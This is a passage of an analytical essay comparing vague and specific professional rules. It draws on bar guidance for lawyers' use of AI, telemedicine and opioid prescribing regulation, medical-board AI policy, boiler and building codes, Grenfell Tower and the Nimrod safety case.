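Bar associations have also become more specific, particularly about recording, billing and AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited human supervision. New York City Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 2026-2* (2026) covers only the use of AI to record, transcribe and summarise conversations with people who aren't clients. Alabama's state bar told lawyers to be open with clients about AI to avoid inflating bills, according to Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing*.

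The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the longest of these texts, at 96 pages, about six times the length of Opinion 512. The association's House of Delegates approved it on 31 October. The 20 guidelines take up about 11 pages, and most of the rest is commentary, including about 19 pages on competence. Separate guidelines cover fees, court submissions and AI systems with authority to act. Katz (2026) reports in *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* that the association wanted, among other things, to "ensure that legal decisions are in human hands".

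The association told lawyers not to bill for time that AI saved or for time spent learning a new tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. Lawyers may bill for checking the output, according to *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026), an article by the compliance software company Captain Compliance. This billing advice repeats the ABA's 2024 advice in more detail. The guidelines are advisory, and the association's committee recommended approving periodic updates to them.

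Florida's state bar issued an opinion on generative AI in January 2024 and may soon add guidance on AI agents. Under its new proposal, agents should never take depositions (the sworn questioning of witnesses before trial), negotiate claims or do anything that calls for a lawyer's own judgement. Lawyers would also have to tell clients when an AI program is communicating with them or an agent is recording them. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reported on 3 December that an ethics committee would vote the following week, with a final vote likely in the spring.

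The first two bans are easy to apply, since it is clear what a deposition is. The third is a principle, because lawyers will disagree about which activities need their own judgement. An agent that sorts a lawyer's email or schedules meetings, for example, has to decide what is urgent. The proposal lists calendar management as an example of work that carries risks, not as something to ban. The clear bans may also become outdated sooner than the vague one. If agents become good at negotiating small, routine claims, a flat ban could cost clients money without protecting them.

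Guidance from dozens of state and city bars can also conflict. A New York City Bar committee has called for a national framework within the ABA's Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. The framework would still depend on each state adopting it.

### Were the duties too vague?

The case against broad duties is strongest for the first few months after ChatGPT's release. A lawyer who read the ABA's comment on technology in early 2023 would have learned nothing about chatbots inventing court decisions. One of Mata's lawyers testified that he hadn't realised ChatGPT could invent them. A short, specific warning might have helped him, as detailed instructions helped the editors in the experiment by Boussalis and colleagues.

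But his duty was clear, even though he lacked a fact about the tool. Lawyers had a duty to read a case before citing it long before computers existed. Rule 11 already required an inquiry into the law, and the ABA's Model Rules already banned false statements of law to a court. A lawyer needs no fine judgement to apply either rule to a decision that doesn't exist.

Later cases are harder to blame on ignorance. Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, were caught with fake citations and then filed a corrected brief that contained more of them. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee at a firm that had a policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When he learned that quotations in his brief were false, he removed the quotation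 marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The court fined him $2,500. His correction addressed the specific complaint but missed its purpose, which is close to gaming it. More detailed guidance might only have given him more wording to fix.

The cost of checking citations may explain more of the misuse than vague duties do. Suppose that a brief has 20 citations and each takes five minutes to check. At $300 an hour, the check costs $500. If one unchecked brief in 20 contains a fake citation, the court notices half of the fakes, and the usual fine is $5,000, then skipping the check costs the lawyer $125 on average. The fine would have to be $20,000 to match the cost of checking. These illustrative numbers leave out damage to a lawyer's reputation, which can be much worse than the fine, but they show why a tired or overworked lawyer might ignore even a clear rule. Better detection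 would raise the average cost of skipping the check, and letting lawyers bill for their time would reduce what checking costs them. Habit matters as well, since people tend to stop checking a tool that is right 19 times in 20.

Vagueness probably does more harm where lawyers can't tell what the right answer is. It is hard for a sole practitioner to judge whether a particular AI service protects client information well enough, or how far to cut a flat fee when AI does most of the work. The ABA's requirement of consent for self-learning tools and New York's advice on billing at least give such a lawyer something definite to follow. The effect of this guidance is much harder to measure. Anyone can look up a citation, but a judge can't see what a lawyer typed into a chatbot, and a client may never learn how long a task took.

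## What happened when medical boards wrote specific rules for telemedicine?

Lawyers had mostly general duties to guide them when chatbots arrived. Many American medical boards instead wrote specific rules for telemedicine (treating patients at a distance), barring doctors from prescribing drugs to patients they had not first examined in person.

The boards were reacting to websites that began selling prescription drugs in the late 1990s. A customer filled in a questionnaire, a doctor who had never met the customer approved the order, and the drugs came by post. The best-known victim was Ryan Haight, an 18-year-old who died of an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller. He had bought it from an online pharmacy, on a prescription from a doctor who never saw him. In 2008, Congress passed a law in his name that generally requires at least one in-person evaluation before a doctor prescribes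 a controlled drug over the internet. Controlled drugs, such as opioids and stimulants, are drugs the law restricts because people misuse them. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) recounts this history in *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026).

An in-person rule has some advantages against this kind of website. An inspector can check whether an appointment took place much more easily than whether a doctor's judgement was sound, and a website with customers in 50 states can't cheaply examine them all in person. But the rule also prevents some safe care, such as treating a simple rash from a good photograph, and it does nothing about "pill mills", clinics that sell opioid prescriptions to people who turn up in person.

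### Texas and Teladoc

The Texas Medical Board started with fairly flexible wording. Its 2003 rule required a doctor to establish a "proper professional relationship" before prescribing. This meant reaching a diagnosis through acceptable practices "such as" taking a history, examining the patient and ordering tests.

Teladoc, a Dallas company, built its business on phone consultations with doctors. Employers paid a subscription, and an employee who felt ill could ask for a call from a doctor, who would first read any medical records the employee had uploaded. Teladoc's doctors could prescribe some drugs, but not controlled ones.

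In June 2011, the board told Teladoc by letter that the 2003 rule required a face-to-face examination. Teladoc sued, and in 2014 a state appeals court ruled against the board. The court found that the board had in effect replaced "such as" with "including", which turned a list of examples into requirements, and that it could not amend its rule by letter. In January 2015, the board issued an emergency rule requiring a face-to-face visit, but a state court blocked it. The board then went through the full rulemaking procedure and in April adopted a permanent rule requiring a physical examination by "either a face-to-face visit or in-person evaluation".

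The board's separate telemedicine rules allowed some video consultations, but the patient normally had to go to an "established medical site" with a licensed health worker present. The board had just agreed to accept homes that had suitable diagnostic equipment and a live video link. Teladoc's president said the company had looked into setting up medical sites and found it too expensive for patients scattered across the state.

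Teladoc and two of its doctors sued in federal court on 29 April 2015, arguing that the board's members had violated antitrust law by restraining competition. Judge Robert Pitman blocked the rule on 29 May, five days before it would have taken effect. In his order, *Teladoc, Inc. v. Texas Medical Board* (2015), he relied on evidence that a Teladoc consultation typically cost $40, compared with an average of $145 for a doctor's visit and $1,957 for an emergency room visit. About half of Teladoc's patients had no regular doctor.

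The judge did not make a final ruling on whether the board had broken the law. For this hearing, the board chose not to claim the immunity that state bodies can have from antitrust law, and it did not dispute that its members had acted together. The court later refused the board's request to dismiss the case, according to Health Law Advisor's *Another Setback for State Regulatory Boards*.

The Texas legislature ended the dispute in May 2017 with a statute that dropped the in-person requirement. A doctor in Texas can now take on a new patient by video, or by phone if the doctor also uses relevant photographs or medical records. Doctors must meet the same standard of care as in an office, and state agencies cannot set a higher one for telemedicine. Teladoc withdrew its suit that November.

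### A safety rule or a protected market?

The board's defenders can point to limits on what a doctor can diagnose by phone. Doctors who gave evidence for the board said nobody can diagnose some kinds of shoulder pain without seeing the patient. They also described a Teladoc doctor who had prescribed ear drops for what a physical examination later showed was a sinus infection. On this view, the board wrote a reasonable rule for the websites of 2003 and was slow to notice that remote care had improved.

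The dispute was only partly about technology, though, because Teladoc was using the telephone. Texas doctors had long treated one another's patients by phone when on call. The board accepted this, arguing that on-call doctors share a practice and can see the patient's records. One of the doctors who sued replied that he had worked on call without access to electronic records and had relied on what patients told him. Physician assistants in Texas could also prescribe after hearing a patient's symptoms by phone, if a supervising doctor had delegated that power to them.

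These exceptions support the other reading, that the rule protected established doctors from a cheaper competitor. Health Law Advisor describes the board as a group of competing physicians. Judge Pitman was also troubled by the board's use of research. The board had said that a study of Teladoc's patients in California found that phone consultations could lead to misdiagnosis and more follow-up care. Ateev Mehrotra, one of the study's two researchers, told the court that these were hypotheses from its introduction. In the data, 6% of Teladoc calls led to follow-up care, compared with 13% of doctor's office visits and 20% of emergency room visits.

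On these figures, phone care would save money even if four in five callers went on to an office visit. If every follow-up is an office visit at $145, a patient who starts at the office costs about $164 on average and one who starts with Teladoc costs about $49. But this calculation leaves out the harm from missed diagnoses, and follow-up is a poor measure of quality. A patient with a wrong diagnosis may not come back, and the board said that Teladoc's users were younger and healthier than other patients, which would lower their follow-up rate anyway.

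Later research supported the board's worries better than its own evidence had. In 2016, Lori Uscher-Pines, Mehrotra and colleagues compared Teladoc with doctors' offices among members of the same Californian health plan. Teladoc's doctors tested appropriately for strep throat in 3% of cases, compared with 50% in offices. They were also more likely to prescribe unnecessary antibiotics for bronchitis, but less likely to order needless scans for back pain. Teladoc's users did not live disproportionately in areas short of doctors, which weakens the case that Teladoc widened access.

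The protectionist reading explains the board's exceptions better, but both readings can be true, since doctors may sincerely believe that their own kind of care is the safe kind. Even if the board was right about sore throats, its remedy was much broader than the problem. It could have told doctors to arrange a strep test before prescribing antibiotics, however they had met the patient.

### The same standard of care in any medium

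The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), the boards' national association, had already chosen a more general approach. It adopted a model telemedicine policy in April 2014, replacing 2002 guidelines on internet medicine. Under both the 2014 policy and its successor, *The Appropriate Use of Telemedicine Technologies in the Practice of Medicine* (2022), a doctor owes a remote patient the same standard of care as a patient in the office. If the doctor can't meet that standard remotely, the patient has to be seen some other way.

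The 2022 policy explicitly allows a doctor to take on a patient without first meeting them in person. When an office visit would have required a physical examination, the doctor must use images, live video or other means as needed to make the diagnosis. For example, a doctor could prescribe for a rash after seeing a clear photograph but would have to send a patient with suspected appendicitis to someone who could examine them.

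The policy still contains some specific rules. A prescription based only on a static questionnaire, which asks every patient the same fixed questions, is unacceptable. Questionnaires that adapt to the patient's answers are allowed if the doctor can ask more questions. The ban on relying only on static questionnaires addresses the problem of the early websites more precisely than an in-person rule does, because it targets prescribing without a conversation rather than prescribing at a distance.

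The Federation took a general approach but still had to revise its text. Its 2014 policy generally excluded phone calls, emails and faxes from telemedicine, so it would have been little help to Teladoc. The Federation left the policy unchanged for eight years, according to *What Are the FSMB's New Model Telemedicine Guidelines?* (2022), a summary by the telehealth industry group ATA Action. Companies also had an interest in the new wording. The Alliance for Connected Care, which lobbies for telehealth, had urged the Federation to remove in-person requirements from its draft, according to the alliance's *Federation of State Medical Boards Request for Comments*.

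State adoption has been piecemeal. The 2014 model policy was only advisory, as JD Supra noted at the time. The Federation's table *Telemedicine Policies by State* (2020) lists a Kentucky board opinion from June 2014 and Maine guidelines from that September, soon after the model appeared. But Louisiana's board had issued an advisory opinion a month before the model, and Kentucky had had a telemedicine statement since 1997. The Federation's delegates adopted the 2022 policy unanimously, but a Federation official explained in the AMA's *Many state medical boards looking to update telemedicine policy* that boards use it as guidance for their own work and some take only pieces of it. The states did converge on the main point, dropping general in-person requirements, and Texas was widely regarded as the last to do so.

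### What happened when the rules stopped in 2020

The federal in-person rule for controlled drugs lasted until March 2020, when the DEA responded to the pandemic by letting doctors prescribe these drugs to patients they had met only remotely. Many states also relaxed their own rules on telemedicine. Remote visits rose by more than 2,000% in six months, according to the Federation. The effects of the relaxed rules are hard to separate from those of the pandemic, because patients were also avoiding clinics, losing jobs and under great stress.

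The best evidence of benefit comes from the treatment of opioid addiction. Christopher Jones and colleagues (2022), in *JAMA Psychiatry*, studied people on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled Americans, and compared those who started treatment before the pandemic with those who started during it. The share who received addiction care remotely rose from 0.6% to 19.6%. In the pandemic group, patients with remote care were more likely to stay on their medication, and their odds of needing medical treatment for an overdose were about a third lower. Patients who can keep a video appointment may already have more stable lives, so remote care may not explain all of the difference. The study is still evidence against the fear that remote prescribing of these drugs would be a disaster.

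Access improved unevenly, and dropping the in-person rule does little for people who can't get online. The Federation's 2022 policy cites research showing that telemedicine use was much lower in poorer counties and in those with less broadband. It also notes that 25 million Americans had no internet access in 2019.

Some companies, however, made stimulants for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) too easy to get. Among Americans with commercial insurance, the share who filled a stimulant prescription rose from 3.6% in 2016 to 4.1% in 2021, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and it grew fastest among some groups of adults after 2020. Some of these adults probably had previously undiagnosed ADHD, while others were customers of these companies. Cerebral, a mental health company, agreed in 2024 to pay more than $3.6 million to avoid prosecution over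 its prescribing practices. In 2025, a federal jury convicted the founder and the clinical president of another company, Done, of conspiring to distribute Adderall, a stimulant. Prosecutors said Done had kept first appointments under 30 minutes, discouraged follow-up, set up automatic refills and arranged prescriptions for more than 40 million pills.

The prosecutors convicted Done's executives without an in-person rule, relying instead on an old and very general requirement that a prescription must have a legitimate medical purpose and come from a doctor acting in the usual course of practice. But the verdict came about five years after Done began selling subscriptions. An in-person rule would have made this business model illegal from the start, but it would also have banned the remote addiction care that seems to have helped people.

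The federal in-person rule never covered weight-loss drugs such as semaglutide, because they are not controlled substances. In a study in the medical journal *JAMA*, researchers posed as a patient and tried to buy these drugs online. Many websites prescribed them with little or no direct contact with a clinician, and nearly one in five adults who take such drugs report getting the prescription online, according to Pharmacy Times (2026). Of the sites that issued prescriptions, 39 supplied compounded versions, which pharmacies mix themselves and the US drug regulator does not check for safety or quality, according to Healthcare Brew's *Some telehealth GLP-1 prescriptions have little clinician oversight, little regulation*. AJMC (2026) reports that the researchers concluded some sites put "quick prescriptions over comprehensive care".

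Doctors at these sites owed their patients the ordinary standard of care, so the study suggests that a general duty alone does not prevent hasty prescribing. As epocrates points out, the researchers used a single patient profile at one point in time and had no data on what happened after the prescription, so the study doesn't show how many patients were harmed. George Washington University's *The Online GLP-1 Marketplace* calls for a system to record harms from online prescribing.

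### The federal rules in 2026

The 2008 law allowed an exception for doctors with a special telemedicine registration, but for years no doctor could get that registration because the DEA had not created it. In 2018, Congress gave the agency a year to do so. The agency missed that deadline, and after the pandemic it extended the temporary arrangements four times. It published a permanent rule on 2 December 2026, 18 years after the law.

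Without the new rule, patients who had received their prescriptions by video for years would have needed an in-person evaluation starting in January 2027. A Las Vegas psychiatrist quoted in *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth* (Backus, 2026) said a patient in rural Nevada might have faced a six-hour drive.

The rule regulates who the doctor is and what records the doctor keeps, rather than whether the doctor has met the patient. One registration covers lower-risk controlled drugs, including many sedatives and buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction. A second adds the most tightly controlled drugs, such as stimulants, and is open only to seven specialties, including psychiatry and paediatrics. Doctors also need a $55 registration for each state where they have patients, and must check databases of patients' earlier prescriptions. The temporary arrangements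 continue until 15 August 2027, and doctors who apply by then can keep prescribing while they wait for a decision.

The DEA dropped several specific rules from its 2025 proposal after receiving 6,475 comments. *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (Kuntz, 2026) lists among them a requirement that doctor and patient be in the same state when the doctor prescribes the most tightly controlled drugs, and a 50% cap on the share of those prescriptions that a doctor could issue remotely. Suppose that a psychiatrist writes one stimulant prescription a month for each of 100 patients. The cap would have allowed the psychiatrist to treat 40 of them by video but not 60, regardless of how careful the diagnoses were. A doctor over the cap could have complied by writing more stimulant prescriptions in the office.

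*DEA finalizes telehealth prescribing framework for controlled substances* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that telehealth lobbyists say parts of the final rule could still limit access. In its accompanying press release, the agency describes the rule as a durable replacement for repeated temporary extensions (DEA, 2026). Some of the rule's reporting duties don't apply until 2032, so nobody will be able to judge the whole system for years.

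### When advice on opioid doses became a limit

In another medical case, the status of the guidance changed although the technology hardly did. In 2016, the CDC published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain, written mainly for family doctors. It advised them to reassess benefits and risks before raising a dose to the equivalent of 50 milligrams of morphine a day, and to avoid going to 90 or "carefully justify" doing so. Oxycodone counts as one and a half times as strong as morphine, so a patient who takes 20 milligrams of it three times a day is at 90.

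The guideline was voluntary, but states wrote limits on opioid prescriptions into law, and insurers and pharmacies began questioning or refusing prescriptions above its figures. They adopted the number more readily than the judgement meant to go with it. A pharmacy's computer can compare a dose with 90 but can't assess a doctor's reasons for exceeding it. Some doctors cut the doses of patients who had taken high doses for years, although the advice was chiefly about whether to increase a dose. In 2019, the people who wrote the guideline warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that it was being misapplied.

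In a 2021 *JAMA* study, Alicia Agnoli and colleagues followed more than 113,000 patients on stable, higher doses. Patients whose doctors had reduced the dose had 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal episodes per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 among the others. They also had more than twice the rate of mental health crises. Doctors may have reduced doses for patients who were already in trouble, so the reductions may not have caused all of the difference.

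In 2022, the CDC took the dose figures out of its recommendations. In the supporting text, it still says that many patients gain little from going above 50 milligrams, and warns against treating the guideline as an inflexible standard. Laws and insurers' systems based on the old figures did not change automatically. A body that publishes a number as advice therefore can't count on others to treat it that way.

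### Responsibility for medical AI

The Federation dealt with AI much as it had with telemedicine. It chose ethical principles over rules for particular uses because the technology was changing fast, according to *FSMB Recommendations for the Ethical Integration of AI in Healthcare*. Its policy, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), holds doctors ultimately responsible for any use of AI, as the bar associations did with lawyers.

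Under the policy, a doctor who follows an AI system's recommendation must be able to give a medical reason, and one who departs from it should record why. If nobody can trace how the system reached its answer, the doctor must still offer a "reasonable interpretation" of it. This may be hard to do honestly, because a plausible explanation of an AI system's output need not be the true one. Doctors should also tell patients when and how they use AI. The policy's background section was already out of date when it was published, though this did not affect the duties. It gave the largest language model's size as 175 billion parameters, but researchers had already described much larger ones.

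Some states have turned parts of this advice into rules. Since January 2025, California has required clinics to add a notice to messages that generative AI writes about a patient's health, and to explain how to reach a human. Clinics can omit the notice if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message, so a hurried nurse could approve drafts unread and still appear to qualify for the exemption. Texas requires doctors who use AI in diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records it creates. Illinois went further in 2025 and banned AI from providing therapy.

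The Federation's principle works less well when no doctor is involved. Its 2024 policy states that medical boards regulate doctors, not tools, which leaves them with little authority over an AI system that treats patients by itself. Utah's AI office authorised a system that renews prescriptions. *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference, 2026) reports that the medical board asked the state to suspend the agreement, and the state refused. By June 2026, Delaware, Kansas and Texas had also passed laws for healthcare AI "sandboxes", which let companies test products under relaxed rules, and seven more states were considering such laws.

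In June 2026, the American Medical Association adopted a policy against using autonomous AI as a substitute for physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*. As in Texas, such a policy may protect patients, doctors' incomes or both. In May 2026, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) set up a group to draft recommendations or model guidelines, with particular attention to AI that works with little or no supervision by a doctor (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). In September, the AI policy on FSMB's public list was still the one from April 2024.

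## How have engineering codes combined goals with detailed methods?

Engineering codes often combine general requirements with specific methods, whereas medical boards mostly chose between a specific rule, such as an in-person examination, and a general standard of care. A regulation states a functional requirement, the performance that a building or machine must achieve. Official guidance then describes a method that inspectors normally accept as meeting the requirement, so following that method works as a kind of safe harbour. Designers can use another method if they have evidence that it performs well enough.

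Early engineering codes were less flexible and mostly told manufacturers what to build. The best-known American example is the code for steam boilers.

### The boiler code

James Watt's steam engines ran at low pressure, and he opposed raising it because he expected boilers to explode. Other engineers raised it after his patent expired in 1800, and explosions on steamboats became common. The software safety researcher Nancy Leveson tells this history in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Engineers quickly learned how steam drove an engine, but they knew little about how pressure built up in a boiler or how corrosion weakened it. They added safety valves, and lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated. Explosions kept increasing, partly because designers had also overestimated the skill of the people who ran and maintained the boilers.

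In 1880, 170 boilers exploded in the United States and killed 259 people, according to insurance records in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), gives 159 explosions for that year and more than 2,000 for the society's first decade. The country had about 100,000 boilers by 1890, so at least one in 500 exploded in an average year.

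In March 1905, an old backup boiler shot through the roof of a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. An inspector had examined the boiler three months earlier. *Learning from Ignorance* (Thomson, 2013), an engineer's history of pressure vessels, reports that the official explanation was a "hidden defect". Massachusetts enacted boiler rules in 1908, after another factory explosion, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published its first national code in 1915.

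The code replaced much of the boilermaker's judgement with calculation. It set the highest working pressure for a riveted drum as:

P = (S × t × E) / (R × F)

Here S is the strength of the steel, t is the thickness of the plate, E is the strength of the riveted seam as a fraction of the solid plate's, R is the drum's radius and F is a safety factor of 5. Suppose a drum has a radius of 36 inches, half-inch steel plates with a strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch (psi), and seams 80% as strong as the plate. Its pressure limit is 22,000 / 180, or about 122 psi, and in theory it would burst only at five times that pressure. The margin allowed for defects that nobody could find or calculate. ASME later reduced the factor to 4 and then to 3.5, which would raise the limit in this example to about 175 psi.

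Many boilers had lap seams, in which one plate overlapped the next and could hide a growing crack from inspectors. The code also barred these seams along the length of larger drums. Some manufacturers opposed the code, and one Philadelphia engineer accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company.

According to ASME, the first edition of its code had 114 small pages, and the 2001 edition had more than 16,000 large ones. ASME also publishes "Code Cases", which permit materials and methods that the main text doesn't cover.

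### Why explosions became rare

Boiler explosions had almost disappeared in the United States by about 1970, although boilers ran at much higher pressures. Boilers and other pressure vessels killed 127 people in North America in the ten years to about 2001, mostly because of human error, according to ACHR News' *Boiler accident reports*. That is about 13 deaths a year or, per person, less than 1% of the 1880 rate.

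The code was only one reason boiler explosions became less common. Thomson also lists better steel, reliable welding, new ways of finding cracks, more careful operation and a better understanding of how metal breaks. Many factories also replaced their steam engines with electric motors, so they had fewer boilers.

ASME's code also had more force than earlier standards because states wrote it into law. A boiler insurer had written detailed standards in 1888, and the manufacturers' association adopted them a year later, but the number of explosions kept rising as more boilers came into use. In 1919, state inspectors formed a National Board to enforce ASME's code consistently. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* quotes an official who had seen a boiler with 22 stamps, one for each set of state rules. By 1924, the board had commissioned 338 inspectors.

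US steamboat laws allow a partial comparison of vague and specific rules. An 1838 federal law told inspectors to certify that boilers were sound but didn't say how to test them. An 1852 law set pressure limits, required tests and created a stronger inspection service. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study of traffic and accidents, found that only the 1852 law had a dramatic initial effect on explosions. This result favours specific rules, but the 1852 law also improved enforcement. The study also found that boilers had been getting safer per person-mile all along, and that federal research may have helped more than regulation did.

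Boilers also suit detailed rules unusually well, because manufacturers made thousands of similar drums and cracks spread the same way in every state.

### One clause of a building code

Buildings vary more than boilers. On 1 January 1993, New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code. The government wanted to make the building industry more innovative and efficient, according to Layton, in *Regulating the Building Industry*. The code's clause on rain and other outside moisture, E2, shows how the layers work:

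- The functional requirement is that a building must have adequate resistance to moisture from outside.
- A performance requirement makes this more concrete. Roofs and exterior walls must keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage.
- An official document called an "acceptable solution" gives construction details, such as how far the metal strips around a window must overlap the wall. The local council has to accept a design that follows it.
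- A designer can also propose an "alternative solution". The council may approve it if there are reasonable grounds to believe that it will meet the performance requirement.

Suppose a builder wants to use a new plaster-coated polystyrene wall. The evidence might include laboratory tests in which machines spray water at the wall, and inspections of older houses with the same wall in a similar climate. The council has to judge whether a few hours of spraying is enough to predict how the wall will perform over decades of rain.

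### New Zealand's leaking houses

In the 1990s and early 2000s, New Zealand builders put up thousands of houses with plastered walls fixed directly to the timber frame, often with little or no roof overhang. Rain got in through cracks and badly sealed windows. Without a gap behind the cladding, the water couldn't drain away, and many frames rotted.

*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) reports that the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated the cost at NZ$11.3 billion, about 6% of the country's annual output. The firm assumed about 42,000 affected homes, or roughly $270,000 each. A higher estimate of $33 billion assumed 110,000 homes at $300,000 each.

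In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), the political scientist Peter May blamed New Zealand's leaky buildings on a lack of accountability. Under prescriptive rules, an inspector can hold a builder to the text. If a code requires results instead, somebody has to be accountable for them. New Zealand relaxed its rules without making sure that anyone was. Builders needed no licence, and owners could hire private certifiers, who competed with councils to approve buildings. The central authority did little to check how well either did this. Leaks often appeared years later, when the company that had built the house no longer existed, and councils ended up paying much of the compensation.

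The people making decisions also learned too slowly from mistakes. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* reports that local authorities ran the system separately, with weak feedback about what was going wrong. One council could approve a type of wall that was already failing in another town. The paper also distinguishes risk, which people can estimate, from uncertainty about how a new system will turn out. Insurers and courts couldn't put a price on the main causes of leaks until enough houses had leaked.

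May's explanation is more convincing than the simpler claim that goals failed and rules would have worked. The detailed methods were partly at fault. In 1998, the official acceptable solution for durability began to allow untreated, kiln-dried pine in wall frames, and this timber rots quickly when it stays wet. Many flats in Vancouver also leaked in the 1980s and 1990s, when British Columbia's building code was still largely prescriptive.

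In 2004 New Zealand replaced the system with a more conservative one that was still performance-based, as *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes. The new system tightened supervision of councils and ended the role of private certifiers. Its acceptable solution for E2 scores each wall on factors such as wind exposure, height and roof overhang. A wall with a high score needs a drained gap behind the cladding, and one with a very high score needs its own design. This scoring resembles the tables that Diver sketched for pilots.

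### Grenfell Tower

England's building rules have similar layers. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* explains that, under the Building Act 1984, ministers make the Building Regulations and approve documents with practical guidance on how to meet them. Requirement B4(1) is that external walls "adequately resist the spread of fire", taking account of the building's height, use and position. Approved Document B gives guidance on how to meet it. Following that guidance counts in a builder's favour in court but, unlike following New Zealand's acceptable solutions, doesn't guarantee compliance.

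On 14 June 2017, fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the tower with aluminium panels that had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The walls failed requirement B4(1) of the Building Regulations, which says that external walls must adequately resist the spread of fire. The inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, explained how so many professionals had let this happen.

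Many of them had treated the guidance as if it were law, and the guidance was badly flawed. It accepted outer surfaces rated Class 0, a rating based on small-scale tests of how a product's surface burned. A panel with a plastic core could pass because its aluminium skin shielded the plastic during the test. Another paragraph restricted combustible "filler material" in tall buildings, but readers disagreed about whether this included a panel's core. Government-funded tests in 2001 had shown that panels of this type burned violently, but the government didn't publish the results or tighten the guidance.

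Manufacturers also manipulated the evidence. Designers could use combustible insulation on a tall building if a full-size model of the wall passed a fire test, but a pass covered only the exact wall tested. The inquiry found that Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, added fire-resistant boards to its test wall in 2014 and concealed them from customers. Kingspan, which made the rest, relied for years on a 2005 test of an atypical wall, even after changing the product. Arconic, which made the panels, hid test results showing how badly they burned when folded into the shape used at Grenfell.

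Unlike the companies that kept their leases just under 90%, these manufacturers corrupted the evidence meant to show whether a product met the goal. A system that allows alternatives depends on such evidence.

The functional requirement at Grenfell was sound, and anyone who had applied it carefully would have rejected the panels. But few people did, because the guidance appeared to make this unnecessary. In 2018, the government responded with a specific rule, banning combustible materials in the external walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres tall. The inquiry also recommended a warning in each section of the guidance that the legal requirements are in the regulations. The government accepted this and plans to publish recommendations for updating Approved Document B in 2027, according to the UK Government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026).

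### How a safety case works

In some industries, regulation centres on evidence of safety. The operator of an oil platform or chemical plant, for example, may have to give the regulator a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain extended this approach to offshore oil after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Some AI developers now write safety cases for their models.

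Suppose that a warehouse wants to use a driverless forklift near its staff. A simple safety case could have six steps:

1. State the claim and its limits. The forklift is safe enough to work near people on a dry indoor floor at up to 1.5 metres per second.
2. List the hazards. The forklift could hit someone, drop its load or catch fire.
3. Explain how the design controls each hazard. The forklift's scanner detects people 3 metres ahead. The forklift travels 0.45 metres in the 0.3 seconds it takes to react and another 0.75 metres while braking, so it stops within 1.2 metres.
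4. Give the evidence. The company put a dummy in front of the forklift 1,000 times, and it stopped every time.
5. Look for weaknesses. Even with no failures in 1,000 tests, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. If people step in front of the forklift 3,000 times a year, that would mean nine failures. The company needs more tests or a second safeguard, such as a bumper that cuts the power.
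6. Repeat the analysis when something changes. If the warehouse doubles the speed to 3 metres per second, the forklift needs 3.9 metres to stop. This is further than its scanner can detect people, so the argument no longer holds.

A safety case can fit each machine better than a single speed limit for all forklifts, as long as someone does the fifth step honestly and the regulator has the skill to check it.

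### The Nimrod safety case

Neither happened with the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) investigated why a safety case completed in 2005 had not prevented the accident. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written it with a team from the Ministry of Defence, and the defence company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser.

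The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the Haddon-Cave review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". Those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork and a "tick-box" exercise. It was full of errors and missed the main dangers. Competent work would have identified the fire risk and avoided the accident, according to the review as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. In *Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference*, a speech published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, Haddon-Cave added that outsourcing the safety case had produced a large amount of paper saying that the aircraft was safe.

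A principle can therefore lead to box-ticking, just as a checklist can. The team began with the conclusion and collected documents to support it. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents that focused on the aircraft's risks and were written by people who knew it, not a return to fixed rules.

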